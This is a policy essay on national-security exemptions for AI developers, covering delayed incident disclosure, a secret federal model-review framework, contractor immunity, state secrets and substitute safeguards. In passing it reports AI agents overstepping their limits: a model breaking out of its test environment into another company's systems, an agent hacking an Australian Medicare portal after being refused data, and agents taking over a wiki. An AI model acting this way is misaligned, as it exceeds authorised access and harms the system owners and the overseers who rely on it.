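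The delay probably had a sound reason. When AT&T disclosed the theft, it said that it was working with law enforcement and that the authorities had arrested at least one person. The press reported in January 2025 that the FBI feared the records could expose its agents' contacts with confidential informants. But the delay left tens of millions of customers unaware for nearly three months that criminals might know whom they had called. Some of them, such as people hiding from a violent relative, might have wanted to act sooner.

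Under this rule, the attorney general decides whether disclosure is dangerous, not whether the attack was. The two are easy to confuse in AI cases. If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's systems, the incident is very serious, but a short public notice that it happened may not help attackers at all, and the seriousness of an incident is usually a reason to tell people about it.

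The Hugging Face break-in shows how much a company can disclose within weeks. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August 2026, after the July incident. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups invited by OpenAI, published an analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work. These details come from Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a campaign group that wants more openness. OpenAI chose what to release and when, so its report doesn't prove that every incident is safe to describe. But a developer that wants to keep all details of a similar incident secret should explain why its case is different.

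A regulator could adapt the AT&T rule for AI incidents. The developer would send the full report to the regulator on time, and a senior official outside the company could delay publication for 30 days by describing the danger in writing. To get another 30 days, the developer would have to show what it had done in the first 30 to remove the danger. If it had done nothing, the official should hesitate to give it more time.

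### Executive Order 14409

In the summer of 2026 the US government created its own secret process for reviewing powerful models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

Under a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work, the director of the NSA decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

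The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for AI models. It also does not excuse a developer from any state law, so a developer that joins the review still has to publish what SB 53 requires, subject to the redactions it allows.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not release it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. An official told the outlet that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, according to Fortune (2026).

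Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the public can't download, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government must store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. These precautions are sensible, and publishing them in general terms probably would not have helped someone steal the model.

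### How voluntary the review is

Events in June make it hard to know how freely developers take part. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export-control power against two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy says that public access to them stopped worldwide within ninety minutes and that the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

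OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that the request was hard to refuse because OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic. The center is a left-leaning think tank and strongly critical of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

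The center's argument about pressure is plausible. A developer can't know whether a refusal would lead to another export order, and the public can't see what the government requested. The center also imagines an administration giving early access to its own party and not to the opposition. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but if the selection were secret, there might be no evidence even if it had.

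The voluntary review of cryptography papers proposed in 1981 was more open. Its terms were public, so researchers could debate them, and authors knew they could reject the NSA's advice. A government that wants developers to trust a voluntary AI review could publicly promise that they may reject its advice, and state when it might use compulsory powers instead.

### What the public cannot check

The case for secrecy is much stronger for some parts of the review than for others.

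| What the public cannot see | Is it classified? | The case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The tests of hacking ability | Yes | Strong. A published test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it |
| The threshold for coverage | Yes, according to Axios | Mixed. An exact figure might reveal the tests, but a rough one would help developers plan |
| The text of the framework | No | Weak. Procedures and confidentiality terms need not contain technical secrets |
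| The names of trusted partners | The order does not say so | Mixed. A list could show thieves where to find a powerful model |
| The rules for choosing partners | The order does not say so | Weak. Companies need them in order to apply or object |

Tech Policy Press suggests that the government could keep its tests classified while publishing a rough measure, based on computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The measure would sometimes be wrong, since a small model may turn out to be good at hacking, but the government could update it and still examine unusual cases.

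A defender of the present arrangement could point out that the government's previous testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency either, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Developers may also share more when they know that nothing will leak. This is a good reason to protect unreleased models and test results, but a developer's willingness to share a model shouldn't depend on keeping the rules for sharing it secret.

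In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter asking the White House to release the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The question was fair because the companies had commented on a draft.

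Protect Democracy sued four agencies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public the right to request government records. It asked for the framework's text, participants and legal basis, but not for the classified tests. The government soon produced 132 pages. It had redacted nearly everything of interest, as Marcus (2026) describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The framework was still unpublished by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

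This secrecy also creates a problem for state officials. A developer might tell California that federal experts have reviewed its model, so the state should accept a shorter safety report. California can't tell from that statement whether the experts found anything wrong. It may not know which version they tested either. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, but a developer could still change its model afterwards.

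The state can ask the developer for the model version, the dates of the review and a letter from the reviewing agency that describes in unclassified terms what it reviewed. The order's tests measure cyber abilities, while SB 53 covers other dangers, including help with biological weapons. Even with an excellent result from the NSA, the developer would still have to write much of the safety report the state requires. If the agency won't let the developer disclose the result, California can still ask for the developer's own tests of the same model, which the ordinary classification rule does not cover.

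## Answering requests for legal immunity

A developer that keeps an accident secret can still lose a lawsuit if the facts come out. Immunity would remove that risk. An official who receives a request for immunity should first check whether the developer has already done what it wants protection for.

A government that grants protection in advance can set terms that the developer must meet to stay protected, as American law does with the defence available to military contractors. Protection granted afterwards, like the immunity Congress gave telephone companies in 2008, can't make the act any safer because it has already happened. It may still be fair to a company that relied on an official's word, but other companies may then expect the same.

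### The contractor defence

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure would hold it shut. A jury awarded the father $725,000.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that state law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

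1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

People generally cannot sue the federal government over its officials' policy choices, and the Court did not want them to challenge the same choices by suing the supplier. The conditions on specifications and conformity ensure that an official considered the disputed feature. The duty to warn exists because a supplier might otherwise hide a risk to keep its contract.

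The government contractor defence has limits. If the government orders a stock helicopter by model number, nobody in government has chosen the design of its hatch. If it orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still add any safety feature that state law requires. In both cases, an injured person could normally sue the manufacturer.

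Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that approval might be "a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. He also thought only Congress should create such a defence. His worry about approval applies strongly to AI, since an official can sign a long technical document about a model without understanding how it will behave.

### A model that fails in military use

Suppose a developer supplies a model that labels vehicles in drone footage. The model labels an American truck as an enemy missile launcher, and a strike kills the soldiers inside. Their families generally can't sue the government over deaths in military service, so they sue the developer.

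The developer would have trouble with the specifications. Nobody writes down how a large model should respond to every image, and a contract might only require it to label 98% of a test set correctly. Like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, that requirement sets a result and leaves the method to the supplier. An ordinary commercial model would resemble the stock helicopter. The developer would have a much better case if an official had made the choice that caused the error, for instance by ordering that the model flag vehicles at a lower confidence level so that the army missed fewer launchers.

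Whether a model met the specifications depends on which version failed. If the army approved one version in March and the developer replaced it in May, the developer would have to show that the new version still met them. One wrong label would not prove a breach of a 98% accuracy requirement, but a model that skipped a human check required by the contract would plainly not conform.

The developer's own records would show whether it had met its duty to warn. If its engineers had seen the model confuse trucks with launchers in dusty conditions, the developer would lose the defence unless it had told the army or the army already knew. But *Boyle* covers only dangers the supplier knew about. A developer that never tested the model on dusty footage would have nothing to disclose, so a legislature that copies the rule should add dangers that ordinary testing would have revealed.

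### What changed in 2026

Two Supreme Court decisions in early 2026 made it harder for contractors to avoid lawsuits. *GEO Group v. Menocal* concerned a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees said the company made them clean common areas without pay and that they could get up to 72 hours in solitary confinement for refusing. They also said it paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO replied that it was working for the government.

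In *Yearsley*, a 1940 case, a contractor built dikes on the Missouri River as the government directed, and the work washed away part of a farm. The contractor did not have to pay. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. The defence protects a contractor that acted within a lawful authorisation. A contractor that loses on this point before trial must wait until the end of the case to appeal.

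Many developers would find that disappointing, because a company with immunity can leave a lawsuit near the start, while a company with a defence may have to hand over documents and go through a trial. In *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, the lawyers Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026) ask whether the same reasoning applies to the *Boyle* defence.

The other case began with a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, an engineering company, under a military programme that required contractors to hire Afghans. The army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him and had let him take tools he used to build the bomb. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted the bomber and suffered brain injuries, sued Fluor under South Carolina law.

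A federal appeals court had blocked the suit because Fluor was supporting combat operations under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The majority held that a contractor cannot use the military's combat role to block such a suit when the government neither ordered nor authorised the conduct. The army had told Fluor to hire Afghans but had not told it to leave this employee unsupervised. The majority also confirmed that federal contractors normally have to obey state law.

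So a developer in the drone example would need to connect the error to something the military had ordered or authorised. Showing that its model was part of a combat operation would not be enough. Likewise, the Pentagon's use of Grok does not show that the Pentagon authorised xAI to run turbines without permits.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent contains the best argument for wider protection. He expected Fluor to blame the military for giving the bomber access to the base, then demand sensitive documents and question commanders about wartime decisions. An AI developer would surely do much the same by arguing that soldiers had misused its model. Cost is another argument for wider protection. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that defence contractors were poised to reconsider their prices. But if the government pays more for a model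 because the developer must cover its own mistakes, the cost at least appears in a budget, whereas injured soldiers would bear it under a broad immunity.

### The telephone companies after 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some communications without warrants. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required a court order for this kind of surveillance inside the United States. The agency needed help from the companies that carried the calls and emails.

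The government sent the companies letters at regular intervals. Every letter said that the president had authorised the activity, and all but one said the attorney general had found it lawful, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). The exception, which covered less than sixty days, said the president's own counsel had found the activity lawful. It dates from the spring of 2004, when senior Justice Department officials refused to approve part of the programme.

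Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver, reportedly refused a request for its customers' call records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, its former chief executive, said in 2006 that Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process, learned that it had none and did not want to seek any, and concluded that handing over the records would break privacy law. Nacchio was then facing charges of insider trading, of which a jury later convicted him, so he had reason to present himself well. But press reports at the time also said that Qwest had refused.

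The New York Times revealed the warrantless programme in December 2005. On 31 January 2006, customers of AT&T filed *Hepting v. AT&T*, alleging that the company had given the NSA direct access to nearly all the communications passing through its domestic network. The government joined the case and asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to dismiss it under the state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. Walker refused in July 2006, and the government appealed.

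By October 2007, more than forty lawsuits seeking a total of hundreds of billions of dollars had reached one judge's court. The total was so high because federal wiretap law allows damages of $10,000 per person. Ten million customers could therefore claim $100 billion without proving any financial loss.

### The 2008 immunity law

Congress ended the suits against the companies with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. Under section 802, a court had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified any one of these facts:

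1. The company acted under an order from the special court that approves intelligence surveillance.
2. It had a written certification of a kind that existing law already recognised.
3. It acted under a directive that surveillance law authorised.
4. It helped with an anti-terrorist programme that the president authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, after receiving a written request stating that he had authorised the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful.
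5. It did not provide the alleged help.

The fourth ground covered the secret programme. A letter stating that the activity was lawful was enough, even if the surveillance was unlawful and the company had no good reason to think otherwise. Someone other than the attorney general could have reached the conclusion that it was lawful.

Courts could review the certification only narrowly. A judge had to accept it if "substantial evidence" supported it, which means only such evidence as a reasonable person might find adequate. If the attorney general said that disclosure would harm national security, the judge had to read the certification in private and could not reveal which ground for immunity applied. A customer who lost might therefore never learn whether the company had helped the NSA.

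Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed one certification publicly and another in secret. He confirmed that the programme had existed but denied that it was the mass collection the customers alleged. Walker dismissed the cases in June 2009. *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes section 802 as apparently unique among immunity laws because it forgave past acts and only the executive could trigger it. An attorney general could in principle have protected one company and left its rival to face trial, which gives the executive another way to reward obedient suppliers.

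The customers in 33 of the lawsuits appealed. They challenged the law itself and did not dispute that Mukasey had enough evidence. They argued that the law let him repeal privacy law case by case, that he was biased because he had publicly supported immunity, and that the court's review was too weak to be meaningful.

In December 2011, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2011) rejected all of these arguments in the same litigation. It reasoned that Congress had created the immunity and the attorney general only stated whether the facts met its conditions. It added that judges routinely apply the substantial evidence test to government decisions, and that officials may hold opinions about policy. The court also stressed that customers could still sue the government, which it called one of the "primary players" in the alleged wiretapping.

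Those suits did not settle the question either. In January 2010, Walker dismissed *Jewel v. NSA*, which some of the same customers had filed against the government in 2008, ruling that they had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency* records that the appeals court revived the case on the day it upheld the immunity law. The case continued for a decade and ended without a ruling on whether the surveillance was lawful. An Islamic charity, Al-Haramain, did persuade Walker in 2010 that the government had wiretapped it illegally. The appeals court overturned that judgment in 2012 because Congress had not clearly allowed people to recover damages from the government for that violation.

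### Whether the companies deserved forgiveness

The companies had a sympathetic case. Officials approached them just after an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, when another seemed likely, and told them in writing that the president had approved the programme. The companies could not see the secret legal opinions behind that assurance. When customers sued, the government's secrecy claim prevented the companies from showing in court what officials had told them, even if they held a valid certification. The Senate committee feared that companies would refuse lawful requests in future if they had to face such suits.

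These are strong reasons to protect a company that received a proper legal order but couldn't prove it, but weaker reasons to protect one that had only a letter. Federal law already gave immunity to a company that held either a court order or a written certification that the law required no warrant and that the government had met every statutory requirement. These terms were known in advance, and a large telephone company had lawyers who could interpret them. If Nacchio's account is right, Qwest asked for legal process and declined the government's request when it received none.

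Congress could have protected the companies' finances without ending the cases. The Congressional Research Service describes a House bill that would have let courts hear the secret evidence under safeguards. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed making the government the defendant in the companies' place, but the Senate rejected this. Either plan would have given the courts a better chance to decide whether the programme was lawful. Congress did order inspectors general to review the programme, and they published an unclassified report in 2009, but they can't award damages.

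If an AI developer requests legal immunity, the legislature should find out what happened before it votes. It can ask for every written assurance the developer had at the time, and pause the lawsuits while a court or inspector reads those assurances. It should have more sympathy for a developer that asked about legal authority and received a false answer than for one that never asked.

### The state secrets privilege

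A developer can sometimes escape a lawsuit without an immunity law if the case can't proceed without secret evidence. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on such evidence in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia in 1948, killing nine men. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the air force's accident report.

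The air force refused, saying that the report would reveal military secrets. The trial judge offered to read it privately, and when the government refused this too, he ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling without reading the report. It held that a judge should not insist on seeing a document when the circumstances already show a reasonable danger to national security. The widows later settled for less than the trial judge had awarded.

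The air force declassified the report, and the daughter of one of the dead men found it in 2000. It described an engine fire and the air force's failure to fit heat shields that its own orders required, but contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2005, partly because details about the aircraft itself might have seemed sensitive during the early Cold War. They may have, but a judge who had read the report in 1950 could have removed those details and let the widows use the passages about the heat shields.

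Under *Reynolds*, only the government can claim or waive the state secrets privilege, and the head of the responsible department must claim it formally after personally considering the matter. So when a developer tells a court that a case involves state secrets, the judge should ask whether a department head has formally claimed the privilege.

In 2009 the Justice Department added a rule that the attorney general must personally approve each claim of the state secrets privilege. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege* (2011), the department also said it would not defend a claim made to hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment. This promise was useful, but it is internal policy that the executive can change.

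Companies benefit when the government asserts the state secrets privilege. Laura Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown University, found that it did so in more than 100 cases between 2001 and 2009, far more than earlier counts suggested. In scores of other cases, litigants raised the privilege because they expected the government to step in, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Law Review Papers on the State Secrets Privilege*. Donohue's *The shadow of state secrets* covers contractors' disputes over patents and trade secrets, as well as claims about defective products, services and the conduct of war. She treats secrecy partly as a litigation strategy.

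A 2010 case shows how much a company can gain when the government claims the state secrets privilege. Five men alleged that Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, had helped plan the flights on which the CIA took them abroad to be tortured. The government joined the case and claimed the privilege, and an appeals court dismissed the suit by six votes to five, without a trial about what the company had known.

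Secrecy can also hurt contractors. *High Court Hears Oral Argument in State Secrets Privilege Case* (Donohue, 2011) describes a dispute over the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the navy ordered in 1988 and later cancelled. The manufacturers said the government had withheld technical information they needed, and the government used the state secrets privilege to block that defence. Later in 2011, the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit, so the government could not use the courts to reclaim $1.35 billion it had already paid. Because the government controls the privilege, it may use it against a developer that counts on official secrecy for protection.

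### Terms for granting immunity

A legislature that wants developers to help with urgent military work can offer protection in advance on terms like these:

1. A named official directed the work in writing before the developer did it, and stated which law allowed it.
2. The developer's acts stayed within that direction.
3. The developer had told the official about every relevant danger that it knew of or that ordinary testing would have revealed.
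4. The developer was not reckless and did not know that the work was unlawful.
5. Injured people can recover from the government whatever they could otherwise have recovered from the developer.

The direction can be secret, as British ministers' directions to telephone companies were, as long as a judge can read it. In an emergency, an official could give it by telephone and confirm it in writing within two days. The direction should describe the task precisely. An instruction to "support operations" would protect almost anything the developer did. An instruction to "deliver version 4 without the usual delay for civilian testing" would protect the developer from a claim about skipping that delay, but not from a claim that it had left the model's weights unguarded.

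The contractor defence does not protect a company that follows an unlawful direction from an official, which seems harsh if the company asked sensible questions and received a convincing but mistaken answer. The legislature could protect a developer that reasonably believed the direction was lawful, and let a court decide whether the belief was reasonable. That would answer the telephone companies' best argument without protecting a company that ignored obvious signs of illegality.

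The exclusion for recklessness applies when the developer knew of a serious risk and went ahead without a good reason. If engineers warned that a model often mislabelled friendly vehicles, and managers shipped it without telling the army, the developer should pay. If the army received the warning and accepted the risk because it had nothing better, the developer should keep its immunity, since the army made the decision.

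Compensation is the term legislators are most likely to leave out of an immunity law. In 1984 Congress made the federal government the only defendant in lawsuits over contractors' work on nuclear weapons tests. Judges then dismissed many claims because the government kept its usual immunity for policy decisions. In 1990, decades after most of the explosions, Congress created a fund that paid between $50,000 and $100,000 to people with certain illnesses. A new immunity law should therefore explicitly waive the government's own immunity for the claims it takes over, including claims by soldiers.

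Developers might be less careful if the government paid for their mistakes. The law can let the government recover the money from any developer that broke the terms, without making the injured person wait for that dispute to end. The payment should also come from the budget of the agency that gave the direction, so that its officials have a reason to ask how dangerous the work is before they sign.

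## Setting conditions that replace the protection removed

When a government lifts a rule for security reasons, the problem the rule was meant to solve remains. Compensation helps people after a model has harmed them but doesn't prevent the harm. An official who grants an exemption should therefore attach a substitute safeguard, a duty on the developer that replaces the lost protection.

To choose a substitute condition, the official can work out whom the rule protected and how. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents so that the state can respond to them and notice patterns. A good substitute would get the same facts, about as quickly, to someone else who can respond and notice patterns. Neither a donation to safety research nor a promise to be careful would do that.

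The developer's response to a proposed substitute is also useful evidence. A developer that objected to publishing a test report because spies might read it should have little trouble showing the report to someone with a security clearance. If it refuses, it may dislike the test itself. It may also have another good reason, such as a shortage of cleared staff, but the official can ask what the reason is and check it.

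Sometimes no substitute is available in time, such as when an army needs a new version within hours. The official can then postpone the test rather than cancel it, setting a date and naming the person who must arrange it.

### Substitutes for five AI duties

| Duty | What it is for | Possible security objection | Substitute safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Makes the developer look for dangers before release | The document would list the model's weaknesses and reveal what an agency uses it for | The developer writes the full assessment and shows it to a cleared reviewer, who confirms in an unclassified letter that it covers every danger the law lists |
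| Outside testing | Finds faults that the developer missed or ignored | Testers would see secret data or delay an urgent delivery | Testers with clearance, from outside the customer agency, do the work. In an emergency they do it within a fixed number of days after delivery |
| Incident reporting | Lets victims protect themselves and officials see patterns | A report could expose an unfixed flaw or a secret operation | The developer sends the full report to a cleared official by the usual deadline, and a short notice to anyone whose systems the model entered |
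| Protection of whistleblowers | Brings out dangers that managers hide | An employee might give secrets to a regulator who has no clearance | Employees keep the same protection from dismissal but report to an inspector general or a legislative committee that may receive secrets |
| Security of model weights | Stops thieves from copying the model | A public description of the defences would help thieves | The developer publishes no description, meets a government standard at least as strict, and lets outside specialists try to break in |

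A developer can have a good security reason for not describing how it guards its weights, but hardly ever for guarding them less well.

Testing after delivery works only if someone can still withdraw the model. An army can switch off a version that runs on its own computers. Forrest (2026) warns in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that government action after a release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. If the developer has already released the weights publicly, a late test might find a serious fault that nobody can remove from the downloaded copies.

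Employees need a lawful way to report concerns about secret work. A 1998 US law already lets employees of intelligence contractors report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, and through that office to the congressional intelligence committees. But an engineer who moves from working on a commercial chatbot to a secret version of it may never have heard of this law. The exemption should require the developer to tell everyone on the project whom they may contact, and to remove any terms in their confidentiality agreements that would stop them from doing so.

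### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows why governments should reroute incident reports rather than drop them. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. It failed to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

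OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The breach went unrecorded for up to 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling the victim, and the news took another nine days to move up through the Australian government. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay. A deadline of 15 days from discovery, like California's, would roughly halve the second, and an emergency contact who answers at any hour would shorten the third.

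Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Australian officials were furious about the wait. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also criticised the use of a general mailbox and said the incident would inform his government's AI legislation. The breach seems to have done little damage. The portal held non-sensitive information about the health service, and by late September investigators had found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's personal records.

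National security had nothing to do with the delay, and OpenAI did not claim that it had. But if the agent had been doing secret research for an American intelligence agency, OpenAI would have had a good reason to hide the task, even though Services Australia's server would still have been vulnerable.

OpenAI's email shows how little information a victim needs. The company explained that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It described what the model had read and mentioned a small test file the model had created. OpenAI could have written all of this without saying why the agent was there. If even the company's name were secret, an American security agency could have passed the warning to its Australian counterpart, and a cleared official could have received the full report.

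Voluntary disclosure is a poor replacement for a reporting duty. A group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

### Limits on scope

An exemption should cover only the system, use and site that the developer's evidence addressed. For instance, an official might exempt version 4 of a model when it is used at one air base to label vehicles in drone footage. If the army later wanted the model to choose targets, the developer would have to apply again, because a mistake in that use would do much more harm.

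Tying the exemption to a version number causes a practical problem, because developers change their models often and a security fix shouldn't have to wait for paperwork. The exemption could allow repairs that add no new abilities, as long as the developer tells the official about them within a few days. A retrained model would need new approval.

The commercial version stays under the ordinary rules even if it shares weights with the exempted one. If military testers discover that both versions will help a user attack a water plant, the developer has to fix the public chatbot too. It may need to keep the testers' method secret, but it must still include the danger in its risk assessment, even though it learned of the danger through exempted work.

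The developer should also agree not to use the exemption in marketing. A hospital might read "exempt from state testing for national security reasons" as a sign that the government had found the model unusually safe, when it had only decided that the need for the model was unusually urgent. American courts protect truthful advertising, so the safest condition is a narrow one that forbids any suggestion of official approval. It should allow disclosures required by law, since a listed company may have to tell investors that its business depends on an exemption.

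Finally, a senior executive with authority over the project should sign a statement when the exemption begins and regularly afterwards. The executive would confirm that the reason for the exemption still holds, that the developer has used it only for the named system, use and site, and that each substitute safeguard is working. The statement should also describe what the executive checked, because otherwise company lawyers will limit it to what the executive happens to know.

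In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison in most cases. That law covers federal matters, so a state would need its own penalty. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much to a company large enough for the law to cover. A penalty for the person who signed would probably get more attention.

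### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver shows how badly things can go when a government lifts outside rules without adequately replacing them. The plant made parts for nuclear bombs from 1952 to 1989, and Rockwell International ran it for the Department of Energy for roughly the last 15 years of that period. The department was therefore both Rockwell's customer and its main supervisor.

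Congress had exempted the department from the ordinary federal rules on workers' safety and expected it to write its own, but it had not properly done so, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. Prosecutors later found evidence of safety violations but could not bring charges over them. For much of Rockwell's time at the plant, the department also had the equivalent of only two full-time people on environmental oversight.

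The department's other dealings with its contractors didn't encourage strictness either. The contractors' profits depended on subjective performance ratings, and they were protected from most financial risks, according to *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003), a history on the department's own website.

In June 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant. Together with the Justice Department, they seized 135 boxes of records there and another 49 from Energy Department offices in New Mexico, according to Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*. A grand jury then heard 110 witnesses.

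The Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (1993) describes some of the testimony. A worker said he had warned his foreman about leaking blocks of hazardous waste, and the foreman told him to cap them with concrete to fool inspectors. An Energy Department inspector said that after he reported leaks, the plant's manager built a fence to keep him away from the blocks. Another worker said managers had threatened her after she began talking to the FBI. The department evidently had at least one conscientious inspector, but he could do little without his superiors' support.

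One incinerator was exempt from the hazardous waste rules because it supposedly recovered plutonium. Prosecutors wrote in 1992 that it had recovered none since at least 1980. Nobody had withdrawn the exemption by the time of the raid, at least nine years after recovery stopped. An annual signed statement would have forced an executive to either admit that recovery had stopped or lie in writing.

Rockwell pleaded guilty in March 1992 to five felonies and five misdemeanours and agreed to pay $18.5 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Loses Bid to Overturn Fine* reports that an appeals court later refused to let the company undo the agreement. Prosecutors said none of the violations had caused pollution that would imminently endanger people outside the plant.

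A House subcommittee thought Rockwell had escaped lightly. It calculated that the fine was $4 million less than the company had earned from running the plant between 1987 and 1989, when it committed its crimes. According to Engineering News-Record's *Report charges feds pulled punches on criminal probe*, the Justice Department called the subcommittee's report misleading and incomplete, and said that prosecutors had made sound judgements from the evidence. The lead prosecutor did think there might have been some basis for charging individuals with false statements, but nobody faced such a charge.

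Prosecutors also brought no charges over the hazardous waste burned in the incinerator, because the Energy Department had "endorsed and directed" the burning. They wrote that the department's local office "identified with rather than regulated Rockwell". An AI developer could be in the same position if the military both used its model and supervised its safety. Officials who had approved a dangerous shortcut could hardly punish the developer for taking it, so someone outside the customer agency should oversee at least one of the substitute safeguards.

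### Reactors under Energy Department authority

The Energy Department took on a larger supervisory role in 2025. Companies normally need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, to build a commercial reactor. The department has always been able to approve its own reactors, usually a handful on government land. In May 2025 President Trump told it to use this power to approve at least three experimental reactors designed by private companies. The goal was for each to reach criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, by 4 July 2026. The department selected 11 projects from ten companies.

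Officials then rewrote the department's internal safety orders and shared them with the companies but not the public. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) compares more than a dozen of the new orders with the old ones and finds that over 750 pages were deleted, about two-thirds of the total.

| Subject | What changed | The department's reply |
|---|---|---|
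| Radiation doses | The orders dropped the principle that operators should keep doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can | The standards "have not changed" |
| Critical safety systems | Each system no longer needs its own designated engineer | The requirement was an "unnecessary burden", and other processes ensure safety |
| Site security | One 23-page order replaced seven directives totalling over 500 pages | The department removed nothing significant to security |
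| Radioactive waste in public sewers | Discharges went from "prohibited", with some exceptions, to something that companies should avoid | The changes still protect people from "undue risks", and the department follows federal environmental rules |

The Department of Energy gives a fuller defence in *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026). It argues that the ordinary licensing process was designed for large water-cooled reactors, so developers of other designs had to spend too long getting exceptions. The new process sets safety standards but leaves more of the detail to the developer, and it has 11 steps before construction instead of 17. The department still reviews each design but says the developer "is responsible for ensuring the safety of the reactor".

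This is partly convincing, because old rules can fit new technology badly, and a standard that specifies a result can protect people as well as one that specifies a method. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, agrees that the principle on radiation doses is worth reconsidering because people have sometimes applied it too strictly. But she called the rewrite "very clearly a loosening". An inspector can enforce a ban on discharges more easily than advice to avoid them.

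The department did add some protections. About a dozen experts on loan from the NRC joined about 30 reviewers from across the department, so people from the ordinary regulator saw the designs. But each company also got a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application, and the team's members report directly to the energy secretary. The department says these teams have no authority over the reviewers, but a reviewer who wanted more time would still know that the secretary's representatives were waiting.

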